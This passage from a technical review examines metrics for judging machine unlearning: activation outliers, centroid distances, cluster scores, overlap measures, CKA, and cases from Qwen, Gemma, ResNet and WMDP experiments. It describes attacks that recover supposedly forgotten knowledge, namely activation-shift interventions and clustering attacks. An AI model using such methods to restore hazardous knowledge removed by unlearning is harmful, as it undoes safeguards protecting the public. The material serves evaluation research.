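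Newer models can have far larger activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 27 versions of open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest activation they found at a representative layer was 13,248, in a token vector whose median absolute value was 5. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 1,656, with a median of 1.5. Not every model has such large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers.

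These "massive activations" tend to occur at a single token position and barely change with the input, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). This makes them especially troublesome when a researcher averages over all the tokens in a text, because the average then depends on the text's length. Suppose one token in every text has a value of 13,000 in some dimension, and the other tokens are close to zero there. If the forget texts are 50 tokens long and the retain texts are 100, their averages in that dimension will be about 260 and 130, so their centroids will be about 130 apart there because of length alone. Using the last token's vector avoids this problem, unless the massive activation is at the last token.

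### Unlearning in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed use of centroid distances in a language model. They translated the TOFU questions about fictitious authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on the questions in various combinations of languages. They then made the models forget 1% of the authors, mainly by training them to prefer answers such as "I'm not sure" to the correct ones.

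At each layer, they took the representation of the last token of every forget question and scaled it to length 1. They measured distances among three versions of the model: the base model, which had not been trained on the authors; the fine-tuned model, which had; and the unlearned model.

Between the fine-tuned and unlearned models, the average pairwise distance was small in the early and middle layers and grew sharply near the output. The centroid distance stayed roughly constant across layers for most languages. Xiang and colleagues explain this by splitting each question's movement into two parts:

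$$\Delta_i = g + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g$ is the shift common to all questions and $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to question $i$. If $g$ is the mean shift, the specific parts average to zero, and the mean squared movement is exactly $\lVert g \rVert^2$ plus the mean of $\lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert^2$. For illustration, let the common shift have length 0.2 throughout. If the typical movement (the root of the mean square) rises from 0.25 in an early layer to 0.8 in a late one, the specific part rises from 0.15 to about 0.77. A constant centroid distance can therefore conceal a large change in individual representations.

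The pairwise distances match the cosine similarities that the paper reports, but this is not independent confirmation, because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is always $2 - 2\cos\theta$. A distance of 0.2, for example, corresponds to a cosine of 0.98. Scaling to length 1 also hides any change in the size of the activations.

Unlike the other languages, Chinese showed a marked rise in centroid distance at around layers 8–18, before returning to a level similar to theirs. The average distance that individual questions move is never smaller than the distance between centroids, so the Chinese questions must have moved substantially in those layers. This limits the paper's broader claim that unlearning leaves early and middle layers largely intact. The paper shows the distances only as heatmaps, so the size of the rise is hard to judge. A few dominant dimensions could have caused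 it, given the values that Chen and colleagues found in the same base model, and scaling a whole vector to length 1 doesn't reduce any dimension's share of it. Repeating the measurement with standardised dimensions would test this.

The unlearned model was also about as far from the base model as the fine-tuned model was. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppressed the knowledge without returning the model to its earlier state. But the base model had not learned about the retained authors either, so even a perfectly unlearned model should be some distance from it. A model fine-tuned only on the retained authors would be a better comparison.

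Xiang and colleagues' stronger evidence for suppression comes from an intervention. They made a separate copy of the fine-tuned model forget a different set of authors and computed the average shift in activations at each layer. Subtracting this shift from the activations of the first unlearned model recovered about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random shifts of the same size had a much weaker effect. These figures are close to a best case for an attacker, because the strength of the intervention was tuned on the forget set itself. But a shift computed from other authors could not have supplied the missing answers, so the unlearned model must still have held much of the information. The result also suggests that the two rounds of unlearning moved representations in a similar direction.

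### Centroids as a training target

Some unlearning methods use centroids to decide where to move the representations of forgotten examples. An early one is DUCK (Cotogni, Bonato and colleagues, 2023), designed for image classifiers. It computes the centroid of each retained class and finds the one closest to each forget image by cosine distance. Training moves the image's representation towards that centroid, while an ordinary classification loss preserves accuracy on the retain set.

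In the toy classifier, the airplane at $(3, 1)$ has a cosine distance of 0.4 from the bird at $(1, 3)$ and about 1.9 from the car, so DUCK would push it towards the bird. The forget loss depends only on direction, so it would be zero at $(1, 3)$ and also at $(10, 30)$, which is far from any bird in Euclidean distance.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, DUCK reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 77.5% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 77.6% to 77.2%. Without the retain loss, accuracy on the other classes fell to 60.2%. Cotogni and colleagues also measured how densely images from the forgotten class clustered around their own centroid. They reduced the CIFAR-10 representations to nine dimensions and divided the number of images near each centroid by the volume of the sphere containing them. After unlearning, the density of the forgotten class dropped to a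 level similar to that in a retrained model.

This is good evidence that DUCK disperses the class, but weaker evidence that the result resembles retraining, because density does not depend on where the images went. Density is also very sensitive to distance, since doubling the radius of a nine-dimensional sphere multiplies its volume by 512.

Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta (2024), in *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?*, replaced the cosine distance with a modified Mahalanobis distance. Their method, SCAR, aligns each forget example with the distribution of the nearest wrong class, which accounts for the shape of the class as well as its centre.

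Moving examples to the wrong centroid may leave much of the original representation in place. *Erase at the Core* (2026) tested DUCK on a larger image classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 100 classes to forget. Accuracy on those classes fell from 82.9% to 0.1%. But DUCK's representations scored 86.4 for similarity to the original model's, on a scale where the original scores 100, compared with 78.7 for a retrained model.

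## Cluster scores and measures of overlap

A distance between centroids means little without the spread of the groups for comparison. Cluster scores combine distance and spread in a single number and can cover all of a classifier's classes at once. Statisticians designed them to judge clustering algorithms, which sort unlabelled points into groups, and researchers now also apply them to the representations of unlearned models.

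### Three cluster scores

The silhouette score starts from a single point $i$. Let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

Suppose one cluster has points at 0 and 1 on a line, and another has points at 2.5 and 3.5. The point at 0 is 1 away from the other point in its cluster and on average 3 away from the points in the other cluster, so it scores $(3 - 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. The point at 1 scores $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$. By symmetry, the other two points have the same scores, so the average over all four is 0.58. A score near 1 means points lie much closer to their own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means they lie closer to another cluster.

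The Calinski-Harabasz score compares dispersion between clusters with dispersion within them:

$$\mathrm{CH} = \frac{B}{W} \cdot \frac{n - k}{k - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of points and $k$ the number of clusters. $B$ is the sum, over all points, of the squared distance from the point's cluster centroid to the overall centroid. $W$ is the sum of the squared distances from the points to their own cluster centroids. In the example, the centroids are at 0.5 and 3, and the overall centroid is at 1.75. So $B = 4 \times 1.25^2 = 6.25$, $W = 4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, and the score is $6.25 \times 2 = 12.5$. Higher scores mean better separation, and there is no upper limit.

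The Davies-Bouldin score runs the other way, with lower values for better separation:

$$\mathrm{DB} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j \neq i} \frac{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}{d(c_i, c_j)}$$

Here, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of cluster $i$'s points from its centroid $c_i$, and $d(c_i, c_j)$ is the distance between two centroids. For each cluster, the maximum selects the least well separated neighbour. In the example, the score is $(0.5 + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.4$.

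### Where the labels come from

All three scores require a cluster label for each point. If the labels are the true concepts, the score measures whether the concepts occupy separate regions. The same points can score very differently under different labels. *A Distance-based Separability Measure for Internal Cluster Validation* (2021) illustrates this with its own score, which is high for two clusters with the correct labels, lower with incorrect ones and close to zero with random ones. In the four-point example, pairing 0 with 2.5 and 1 with 3.5 reduces the silhouette from 0.58 to −0.3.

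When a clustering algorithm supplies the labels, the score tends to be positive even where no real groups exist, because the algorithm looks for compact groups. For example, splitting the evenly spaced points 0, 1, 2 and 3 down the middle gives a silhouette of 0.47. The groups may also have nothing to do with the concept, since an algorithm could sort photographs by background colour. *Clustering* (2022), an introduction to these methods, warns that such scores provide very little information about whether a grouping matches the true one.

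Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, call these scores internal measures because they depend only on the points and the grouping. External measures compare the grouping with the true labels. Clustering accuracy, for example, is the share of points that get the right label once each cluster has been matched to a class. An external measure tests more directly whether someone without labels could recover a forgotten class. If 900 of 1,000 airplane images end up in one cluster with only 50 other images, the class is easy to recover, regardless of the silhouette score.

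### Why the same separation can give different scores

Some of the scores depend on the number of points or clusters as well as on how the points are arranged. If we duplicate every point in the four-point example, $B$ and $W$ both double, but $n - k$ rises from 2 to 6, so the Calinski-Harabasz score triples to 37.5. The Davies-Bouldin score stays at 0.4. Going from nine clusters to ten lowers the Calinski-Harabasz score by about 11% unless $B/W$ rises to compensate. The Davies-Bouldin score also depends on the number of clusters and the choice of distance, as *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices* (2024) points out.

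According to *Composite Silhouette* (2026), cluster shape, uneven density and especially unequal cluster sizes can distort the silhouette. Unequal sizes are common in unlearning. With 100 forget examples and 4,900 retain examples, 98% of the scores in an average silhouette come from the retain set, so the forget examples could merge completely with another class and barely affect the average.

Cluster scores also depend on the number of dimensions. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) notes that extra dimensions can make clusters easier to tell apart if they carry information about the clusters, but can obscure the clusters otherwise. Suppose two groups have centroids 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The best cut misclassifies about 2% of points, however many dimensions there are. In 10 dimensions, two points from the same group are typically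 $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ apart and two from different groups are $\sqrt{20 + 16} = 6$ apart, so the silhouette is about 0.25. In 512 dimensions, the distances are 32 and 32.25, and the silhouette is about 0.008. Wang and Ye show that under fairly general conditions the silhouette tends to zero as dimensions are added. A linear classifier may therefore separate two classes almost perfectly even if their silhouette in a 512-dimensional layer is low.

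Scores from two networks are also hard to compare because each network has its own representation space. Wang and Ye describe one network that puts wide gaps between clusters but makes a few errors at the boundaries, and another that groups every point correctly with narrower gaps. The first can have the higher silhouette although its grouping is worse. Their Theorem 1 shows that comparing scores across spaces can give the wrong ranking however much data there is, even if the score ranks groupings perfectly within each space. The theorem is about groupings that algorithms find. If the same true labels are used in every space, there is only one grouping to score, but its score still depends on the geometry of each space.

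### Nine clusters or ten

In the workshop paper *DECAF*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2026) use cluster scores to decide whether an unlearned model is safe from a "clustering attack", in which someone recovers a forgotten class by clustering the model's representations without labels.

Their own unlearning method, also called DECAF, uses only the forget set. It adds noise to the images, lowers the probability of the correct class and trains the model to spread its predictions over many classes. This spreading is meant to keep the forgotten images from forming a new cluster inside one of the retained classes.

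Le and colleagues tested whether a class keeps its own cluster after unlearning, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one class to forget. They clustered the representations from the layer before the output into nine groups and into ten. Ten groups should fit better if the forgotten class still has its own cluster, and nine if it has dispersed among the others. They tried several clustering algorithms and kept the best result. The paper describes clustering only the forget set, but comparing nine groups with ten makes sense only if the images come from all ten classes.

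The table gives accuracy in per cent and two of the scores, with the value for nine clusters first. FCS is based on contrastive learning, and MSG suppresses updates to salient features.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Silhouette, 9 → 10 | Davies-Bouldin, 9 → 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 77.3 | 0.0 | 0.106 → 0.102 | 2.141 → 2.232 | Safe |
| Fine-tuning | 82.5 | 30.8 | 0.178 → 0.179 | 1.688 → 1.726 | Unsafe |
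| FCS | 84.5 | 9.0 | 0.218 → 0.205 | 1.549 → 1.610 | Safe |
| MSG | 71.7 | 15.2 | 0.085 → 0.080 | 2.579 → 2.568 | Unsafe |
| Gradient ascent | 37.1 | 18.5 | 0.052 → 0.049 | 3.021 → 2.997 | Unsafe |
| DECAF | 79.4 | 0.1 | 0.185 → 0.183 | 1.682 → 1.700 | Safe |

Le and colleagues don't state how they reached their verdicts, but all six fit the rule that a model counts as safe if all three scores favour nine clusters. Under this rule, fine-tuning fails because its silhouette rises by 0.001, and DECAF passes partly because its silhouette falls by 0.002. The paper does not report how much the scores vary between runs, so readers can't tell whether such differences would recur if the experiment were repeated.

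The Calinski-Harabasz score favours nine clusters for every model, including the unsafe ones, so it never affects a verdict. It also suggests that the clustering was unreliable. For gradient ascent, the score drops from 310.5 with nine clusters to 241.7 with ten, which implies that $B/W$ fell by about 12%. But splitting any of the nine clusters in two can never lower $B/W$, so the ten clusters the algorithm found were a worse fit, by this ratio, than a simple split would have been. An error of that kind could easily change a silhouette by more than 0.002.

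The absolute scores are even harder to interpret. Le and colleagues write that a lower silhouette after unlearning indicates better forgetting, but gradient ascent is judged "unsafe" with half the retrained model's silhouette, while FCS counts as safe with twice that model's silhouette. Ranking the six models by silhouette gives almost the same order as ranking them by retain accuracy, with only fine-tuning and DECAF swapping places. The score covers all the clusters, so it mostly reflects how well a model separates classes overall. Gradient ascent scores lowest because it damaged all the classes, including the nine it was supposed to keep.

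In this experiment, the verdicts also provide no information beyond forget accuracy. The three models judged safe are the three with the lowest forget accuracy, and any forget-accuracy cut-off between 9% and 15% would have produced the same verdicts. That is a weak result for a test meant to detect what accuracy misses. The test would be more convincing if Le and colleagues had included the original model, where ten clusters should clearly score best, and the head-only edit described earlier, which has perfect forget accuracy and unchanged representations. They could also have measured directly how many of the forgotten images the attack recovers.

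### One class among ten

*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* makes a simpler comparison, between one model before and after unlearning. Its method, GPPU, finds the average direction of the forgotten class's representations. It then trains the last layers until images of that class have almost no component in that direction, while preserving accuracy on the other classes. The table shows the scores for a ResNet-18 that unlearned the airplane class of CIFAR-10.

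| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.301 | 0.246 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 1.080 | 1.350 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 12,126.7 | 9,144.9 |

All three scores got worse. The number of images and classes didn't change, so the 25% drop in the Calinski-Harabasz score means that $B/W$ also fell by 25%. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* attributes the changes mainly to the erosion of the airplane class. However, the scores are averages over all ten classes, and airplanes make up a tenth of the test images. If only the airplanes' silhouettes had changed, they would have had to fall by 0.55 on average to lower the overall score by 0.055.

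Such a fall is possible, since the airplanes' silhouette could drop from about 0.30 to about −0.25, with most airplanes closer to another class than to their own. Accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 93.6% to 92.9%, which also fits the paper's explanation. But the retained classes could have become less compact without causing many more errors. A separate silhouette for each class would settle the question.

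The airplane centroid moved away from most other classes at the same time. If GPPU nevertheless made airplanes less well separated, their spread must have grown faster than the distances between centroids. For example, if the distance between two centroids grows by 10% and their Davies-Bouldin ratio rises by 25%, the combined spread of the two classes has grown by about 38%. The scores don't show whether retraining without airplanes would have had the same effect, because the comparison doesn't include a retrained model.

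### Comparing whole distributions

Measures of overlap compare two groups, usually the forget and retain sets, without looking for clusters. The simplest comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, who adapted it from research on few-shot learning. They called it the entanglement score, and later work calls it the variance entanglement score (VES):

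$$\mathrm{VES} = \frac{V_R + V_F}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mu_R - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_F - \mu \rVert^2\right)}$$

$V_R$ and $V_F$ are the average squared distances of retain and forget points from their own centroids, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$, and $\mu$ is the centroid of all the data. A high score means high entanglement. In the four-point example, with one pair as the forget set, the score is $(0.25 + 0.25)/1.5625 = 0.32$.

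The relative sizes of the two sets also affect the score, because a large retain set pulls $\mu$ towards its centroid. If $D$ is the distance between the forget and retain centroids, the denominator is $0.25D^2$ for sets of equal size. With 3,000 forget images and 42,000 retain images, the denominator is about $0.44D^2$, so the score is 43% lower for the same geometry.

Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with forget sets chosen by distance from the overall centroid rather than by concept. They ranked all the training images by this distance and made each forget set from 3,000 consecutive images in a different part of the ranking. The outermost images had the lowest entanglement. On CIFAR-10, the entanglement scores for the low, medium and high sets were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. On the more entangled sets, every unlearning method they tried was worse at matching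 a retrained model's accuracy on forget, retain and test images. Methods that assign wrong labels did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forget image has close neighbours in the retain set, teaching the model a wrong label for it spreads the error to those neighbours.

A score of 310 is still very high. It implies that the distance between the two centroids is only about an eighth of the distance from a typical point to its own centroid. Yet distance from the overall centroid separates the "entangled" sets perfectly, because each forget set consists of all the images within a certain range of that distance. VES does not reflect this because it measures the gap between the groups only through their centroids. The score is infinite for the previous section's two sets of four points, which form rings of radius 1 and 5 around the same centre.

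Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is 1 for identical points and near 0 for distant ones. For forget points $x$ and retain points $y$, with bars for averages over all pairs,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(y, y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

The score is zero if points resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own. If all forget points are in one place and all retain points are in another place far away, the score is $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. If each group is split evenly between the two places, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$.

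With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the MMD² between the two rings is 0.72. At a width of 100, it falls below 0.0001, because the kernel gives every pair of the eight points nearly the same similarity. If the kernel is far too narrow, each point is similar only to itself, and the formula gives $1/n_F + 1/n_R$ for groups of $n_F$ and $n_R$ points, regardless of how they are arranged.

This seems to have happened when Zhao and colleagues used MMD to check their entanglement score. On CIFAR-10, the two measures agreed, with MMD falling from 0.052 to 0.028 as entanglement rose. On CIFAR-100, the entanglement score quadrupled from 964 to 3,877, but MMD stayed at 0.0189, changing by less than 0.1%. With 3,000 forget and 42,000 retain images, an extremely narrow kernel would give an MMD of $\sqrt{1/3000 + 1/42000} \approx 0.0189$. The match suggests that the CIFAR-100 values reflect little more than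 the sizes of the sets. Zhao and colleagues cite these values as support for their score, but they probably provide almost no information about overlap. An unbiased version of MMD avoids this artifact by leaving out the comparison of each point with itself.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one group's points would have to move to reproduce the other group. In one dimension, this is easy to compute. As *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) explains, we sort both groups and pair the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on:

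$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar a_i - \bar b_i)^2$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the sorted values. For the groups $\{0, 1\}$ and $\{2.5, 3.5\}$, each point moves 2.5, so $W_2^2 = 6.25$. In many dimensions, the distance is hard to estimate reliably. The sliced Wasserstein distance therefore projects both groups onto many random lines, computes $W_2^2$ on each line and averages the results. It detects the two rings, because on the horizontal axis, for instance, the points at −1 and 1 would have to move to −5 and 5.

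The sliced distance shrinks as dimensions are added. If one group is a copy of the other, shifted by a distance $D$ in $d$ dimensions, the average over random lines is $D^2/d$, because most of these lines are nearly at right angles to the shift. Its values, like those of VES and MMD, therefore need to be compared with a reference from the same kind of representation.

### Separation before unlearning

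Zhao and colleagues varied the data and kept the model the same, so their forget sets may have differed in more than entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, and everything else was the retain set.

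The experiment used selective gradient masking (SGTM), a training method that channels a topic into a small part of the network, to vary how separately six models represented biology. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units were reserved for biology. With SGTM switched on, biology articles update only the reserved parts. For a random 10% of other articles, the model runs without the reserved parts, so it learns to work without them. The remaining 90% train the whole network as usual. The six models used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training.

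Wybitul and colleagues then measured the overlap between each pair of topic groups. They took 1,024 test texts from each group, averaged the final-layer vectors over each text and scaled each average to length 1. They computed three measures: VES, an unbiased MMD² with five kernel widths, and the sliced Wasserstein distance over 512 random directions. Because the three scales are not comparable, they expressed each result relative to the value for the model trained without SGTM.

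By all three measures, biology became more separate from the retain set as the share of SGTM training increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into two groups, one with less separation and one with more. The retain and adjacent sets served as a control, since SGTM treats them the same way. They also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that adjacent articles contain biology without a biology label, which would make SGTM affect them more than the retain articles.

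They next applied three unlearning methods to every model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and weight divergence regularisation (WDR). WGA raises the loss on biology text, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. WDR also trains on the retain set, but it pushes the weights away from their original values and uses no biology text. For each method, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The side effect is the accompanying rise in loss on other text.

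| Method | Retain cost in the most separated models | Cost on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower than without SGTM | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The WGA result is the clearest, because the costs divide the models into the same two groups as the overlap measures. The exception under RMU is the model with 20% SGTM, which did about as well as the most separated models although the overlap measures put it in the less separated group. RMU's retain costs were also about a hundredth of WDR's, so its fourfold improvement is small in absolute terms.

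This is the best evidence so far that separating a concept before unlearning makes it easier to remove without harming other knowledge. In the two-stage experiment described earlier, the separation stage itself caused some forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues accounted for this by measuring each model's losses from its own starting point. They also used the same data and unlearning methods throughout, so differences in either can't explain the result.

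But SGTM may have changed more than the overlap, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It may also have changed where the knowledge is stored, since the method was designed to concentrate a topic in a few parameters. If biology knowledge sits mostly in the reserved parts of the model, unlearning could be easier because it needs to change fewer weights, regardless of how much the representations overlap. Comparing models with equally concentrated knowledge but different overlap would help separate the two explanations. The study also used only one model for each level of SGTM, so the five seeds cover randomness in the unlearning but not in the original training.

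The experiment doesn't support using separation as a test of whether unlearning worked. Wybitul and colleagues measured overlap before unlearning, with the reserved parts still in place, so even their most separated models still had their biology knowledge. After unlearning, they tracked forgetting only through the loss on biology text, which is an output measure.

### Entangled data and entangled representations

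Papers on language models also use "entanglement" for things other than overlapping representations. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), it means how strongly a fact is connected to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning with a variant of gradient ascent, they recalled those facts less often than others, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25. The paper's explanation is that well-connected facts share parameters with many others in the forget set, so unlearning those others damages them too. Entanglement within the forget set may therefore make removal easier, whereas entanglement with the retain set makes it harder.

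Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, measure entanglement as word overlap between datasets. They designed a variant of RMU, called SRMU, for cases where the forget and retain texts are similar. RMU pushes forget activations towards a random target in all dimensions. SRMU gives each dimension a weight that depends on how active it is on forget texts relative to retain texts:

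$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_F}{v_R}\right)$$

where $v_F$ and $v_R$ are its average activations on the two sets, and a small constant prevents division by zero. A dimension with averages of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 1.39, and one with equal averages gets 0.69. SRMU then divides all the weights by the largest. If that is 1.39, the target for the shared dimension is half as large as the target for the other. SRMU therefore also disturbs shared dimensions, only less.

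SRMU was tested on Zephyr-7B with the hazardous-knowledge questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. The retain set was general Wikipedia text in the low-entanglement condition and text from the same field as the forget set in the high-entanglement condition. In the high-entanglement condition, the two sets shared 20.8% of their individual words in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions, averaged over both fields, followed by accuracy on a general knowledge test.

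| Method | Low entanglement | High entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 54.7 / 58.5 | 54.7 / 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 / 56.9 | 44.8 / 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 / 55.0 | 43.5 / 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 / 57.1 | 37.7 / 52.5 |

With similar forget and retain texts, all three methods caused much less forgetting and more harm to general knowledge. SRMU had the best result on both counts, but its average accuracy of 37.7% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of its advantage came from biology, where accuracy fell to 38.3%, compared with 48.5% for RMU and 49.3% for Adaptive RMU. In cybersecurity, the difference between SRMU (37.1%) and Adaptive RMU (37.7%) was negligible. If SRMU did better because it handles overlap well, we would expect a larger advantage in cybersecurity, where the texts share more words, but two fields are too few to establish a pattern.

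Chen and colleagues conclude that RMU fails under high entanglement because harmful and harmless texts activate the same features. Their results are compatible with this, but they did not measure how much the representations overlap. Changing the retain set also changed what the methods were trained to preserve. When the retain texts are about biology, the loss penalises changes to the model's activations on biology, so we should expect less forgetting even if the geometry of the model's representations makes forgetting no harder. Computing VES or MMD for both conditions before unlearning would show whether the representations overlap more when the texts do.

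## Comparing the unlearned model with the original and with retrained models

A similarity score between an unlearned model's representations and a retrained model's is hard to interpret without also comparing the original model with the retrained one, and retrained models with each other. Suppose an unlearned classifier scores 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model might also score 0.85 without having forgotten anything, because it learned most of the same things as the retrained model. And if two models retrained with different random seeds score only 0.86 against each other, we can't expect an unlearning method to do much better.

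*Unlearning Comparator* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual tool for comparing models two at a time. Users can compare the unlearned model with the original or the retrained model. They can also compare the original with the retrained model to see what change unlearning should aim for.

### Centered kernel alignment

Separately trained networks use their dimensions differently. One network may encode in a single number what another spreads over fifty, so the distance between their vectors for the same image is a poor measure of how similarly they represent it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how similar the inputs are to one another within each model.

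Take $n$ inputs and make their representations in one model the rows of a matrix $X$, and those in the other model the rows of $Y$. Subtract the average row from every row in each matrix. The entries of $XX^{\top}$ are then the dot products between pairs of inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

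The numerator is the sum of the tables' entry-by-entry products. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. *From Charts to Atlas* (2023) writes the score as a ratio of values of HSIC, the measure of dependence that PINT also uses, and notes that rotating the representations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score.

Here are four inputs in three models:

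| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−3, 3) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−3, −3) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (3, −3) | (−1, 0) |

Model B's representation is model A's rotated by 90 degrees and enlarged threefold, so their CKA is exactly 1. Model C has lost the second coordinate and now represents inputs 1 and 2 identically. Its CKA with model A is $16/(\sqrt{32} \times 4) \approx 0.71$, which is fairly high for a model that has lost half of what model A encodes.

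CKA subtracts the average representation, so adding the same vector to every input's representation doesn't change the score. Researchers often compute CKA on the forget set alone. The score then measures how the forget inputs are arranged relative to one another, but not where the whole group lies relative to the retained data. In their proof that matching outputs don't guarantee matching representations, Yong and colleagues shifted the representations of all the forget examples by one vector. Forget-set CKA would be exactly 1 for that pair of models.

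### Where CKA misleads

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most. Suppose model A's first coordinate is ten times as large, so the inputs lie at $(\pm 10, \pm 1)$. Deleting the second coordinate now reduces CKA only to 0.99995, even though inputs 1 and 2 have become identical. If the second coordinate carried the concept, CKA would barely change when the concept was lost. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) attributes this insensitivity to squaring. CKA sums the squares of singular values that measure how strongly the two models share each direction, while a related score, the normalised Bures similarity, sums the singular values themselves. In this example, the related score falls to 0.995, a drop about a hundred times larger than CKA's but still small. CKA is especially prone to this insensitivity in language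 models with one or two dominant dimensions.

A few unusual inputs can instead make similar models look different. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports perturbing 2% of the points in a set of representations and leaving the rest identical. As the perturbation grew, CKA between the two versions fell almost to zero, on both synthetic and real data. A point ten times as long as the others has a dot product with itself that is 100 times as large, or 10,000 times as large once squared.

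CKA also tends to be too high when there are few inputs and many dimensions. If two models' representations are independent random numbers with $d$ dimensions and equal variance, their expected CKA on $n$ inputs is roughly

$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 512 dimensions, two completely unrelated models score about 0.09 on 5,000 images, 0.51 on 500 and 0.84 on 100. This bias could matter in practice because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. It is smaller for real representations, which vary mostly in a few directions, but scores from forget and retain sets of very different sizes are still not directly comparable. Unbiased estimates of HSIC largely correct the bias.

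Papers differ in their choice of estimator and in several other choices. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that versions of CKA with different kernels, HSIC estimators and scoring methods give different values on the same data. Some papers report the arccosine of CKA and others report 1 minus CKA, as *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out, so a CKA of 0.8 could appear as 0.64 or 0.2. Comparing scores within a study is therefore safer than comparing them between studies.

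### A hundred classes removed from ImageNet

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used CKA to test unlearning on a much larger scale than most studies in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and applied nine methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes.

Their output score measures how closely an unlearned model's accuracy matches a retrained model's on the forget and retain images from both the training set and the test set. For each of these four sets, they subtract the accuracy gap from 1, then multiply the four results. DUCK, which moves forget images towards the nearest wrong centroid, had gaps of 0.9, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points, so its score is $0.991 \times 0.986 \times 0.991 \times 0.989 \approx 0.96$.

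They computed CKA on three other image collections: Office-Home (everyday objects), CUB (birds) and DomainNet-126 (photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches). The table shows training accuracy in per cent and the average of the three CKA scores, multiplied by 100. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forget image the retained label to which the original model assigned the highest probability.

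| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Output score | CKA with retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | – | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9 | 79.5 | 0.78 | 82.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 0.94 | 86.9 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 0.96 | 86.3 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1 | 73.9 | 0.92 | 79.2 |
| SCAR | 4.2 | 80.5 | 0.87 | 66.1 |
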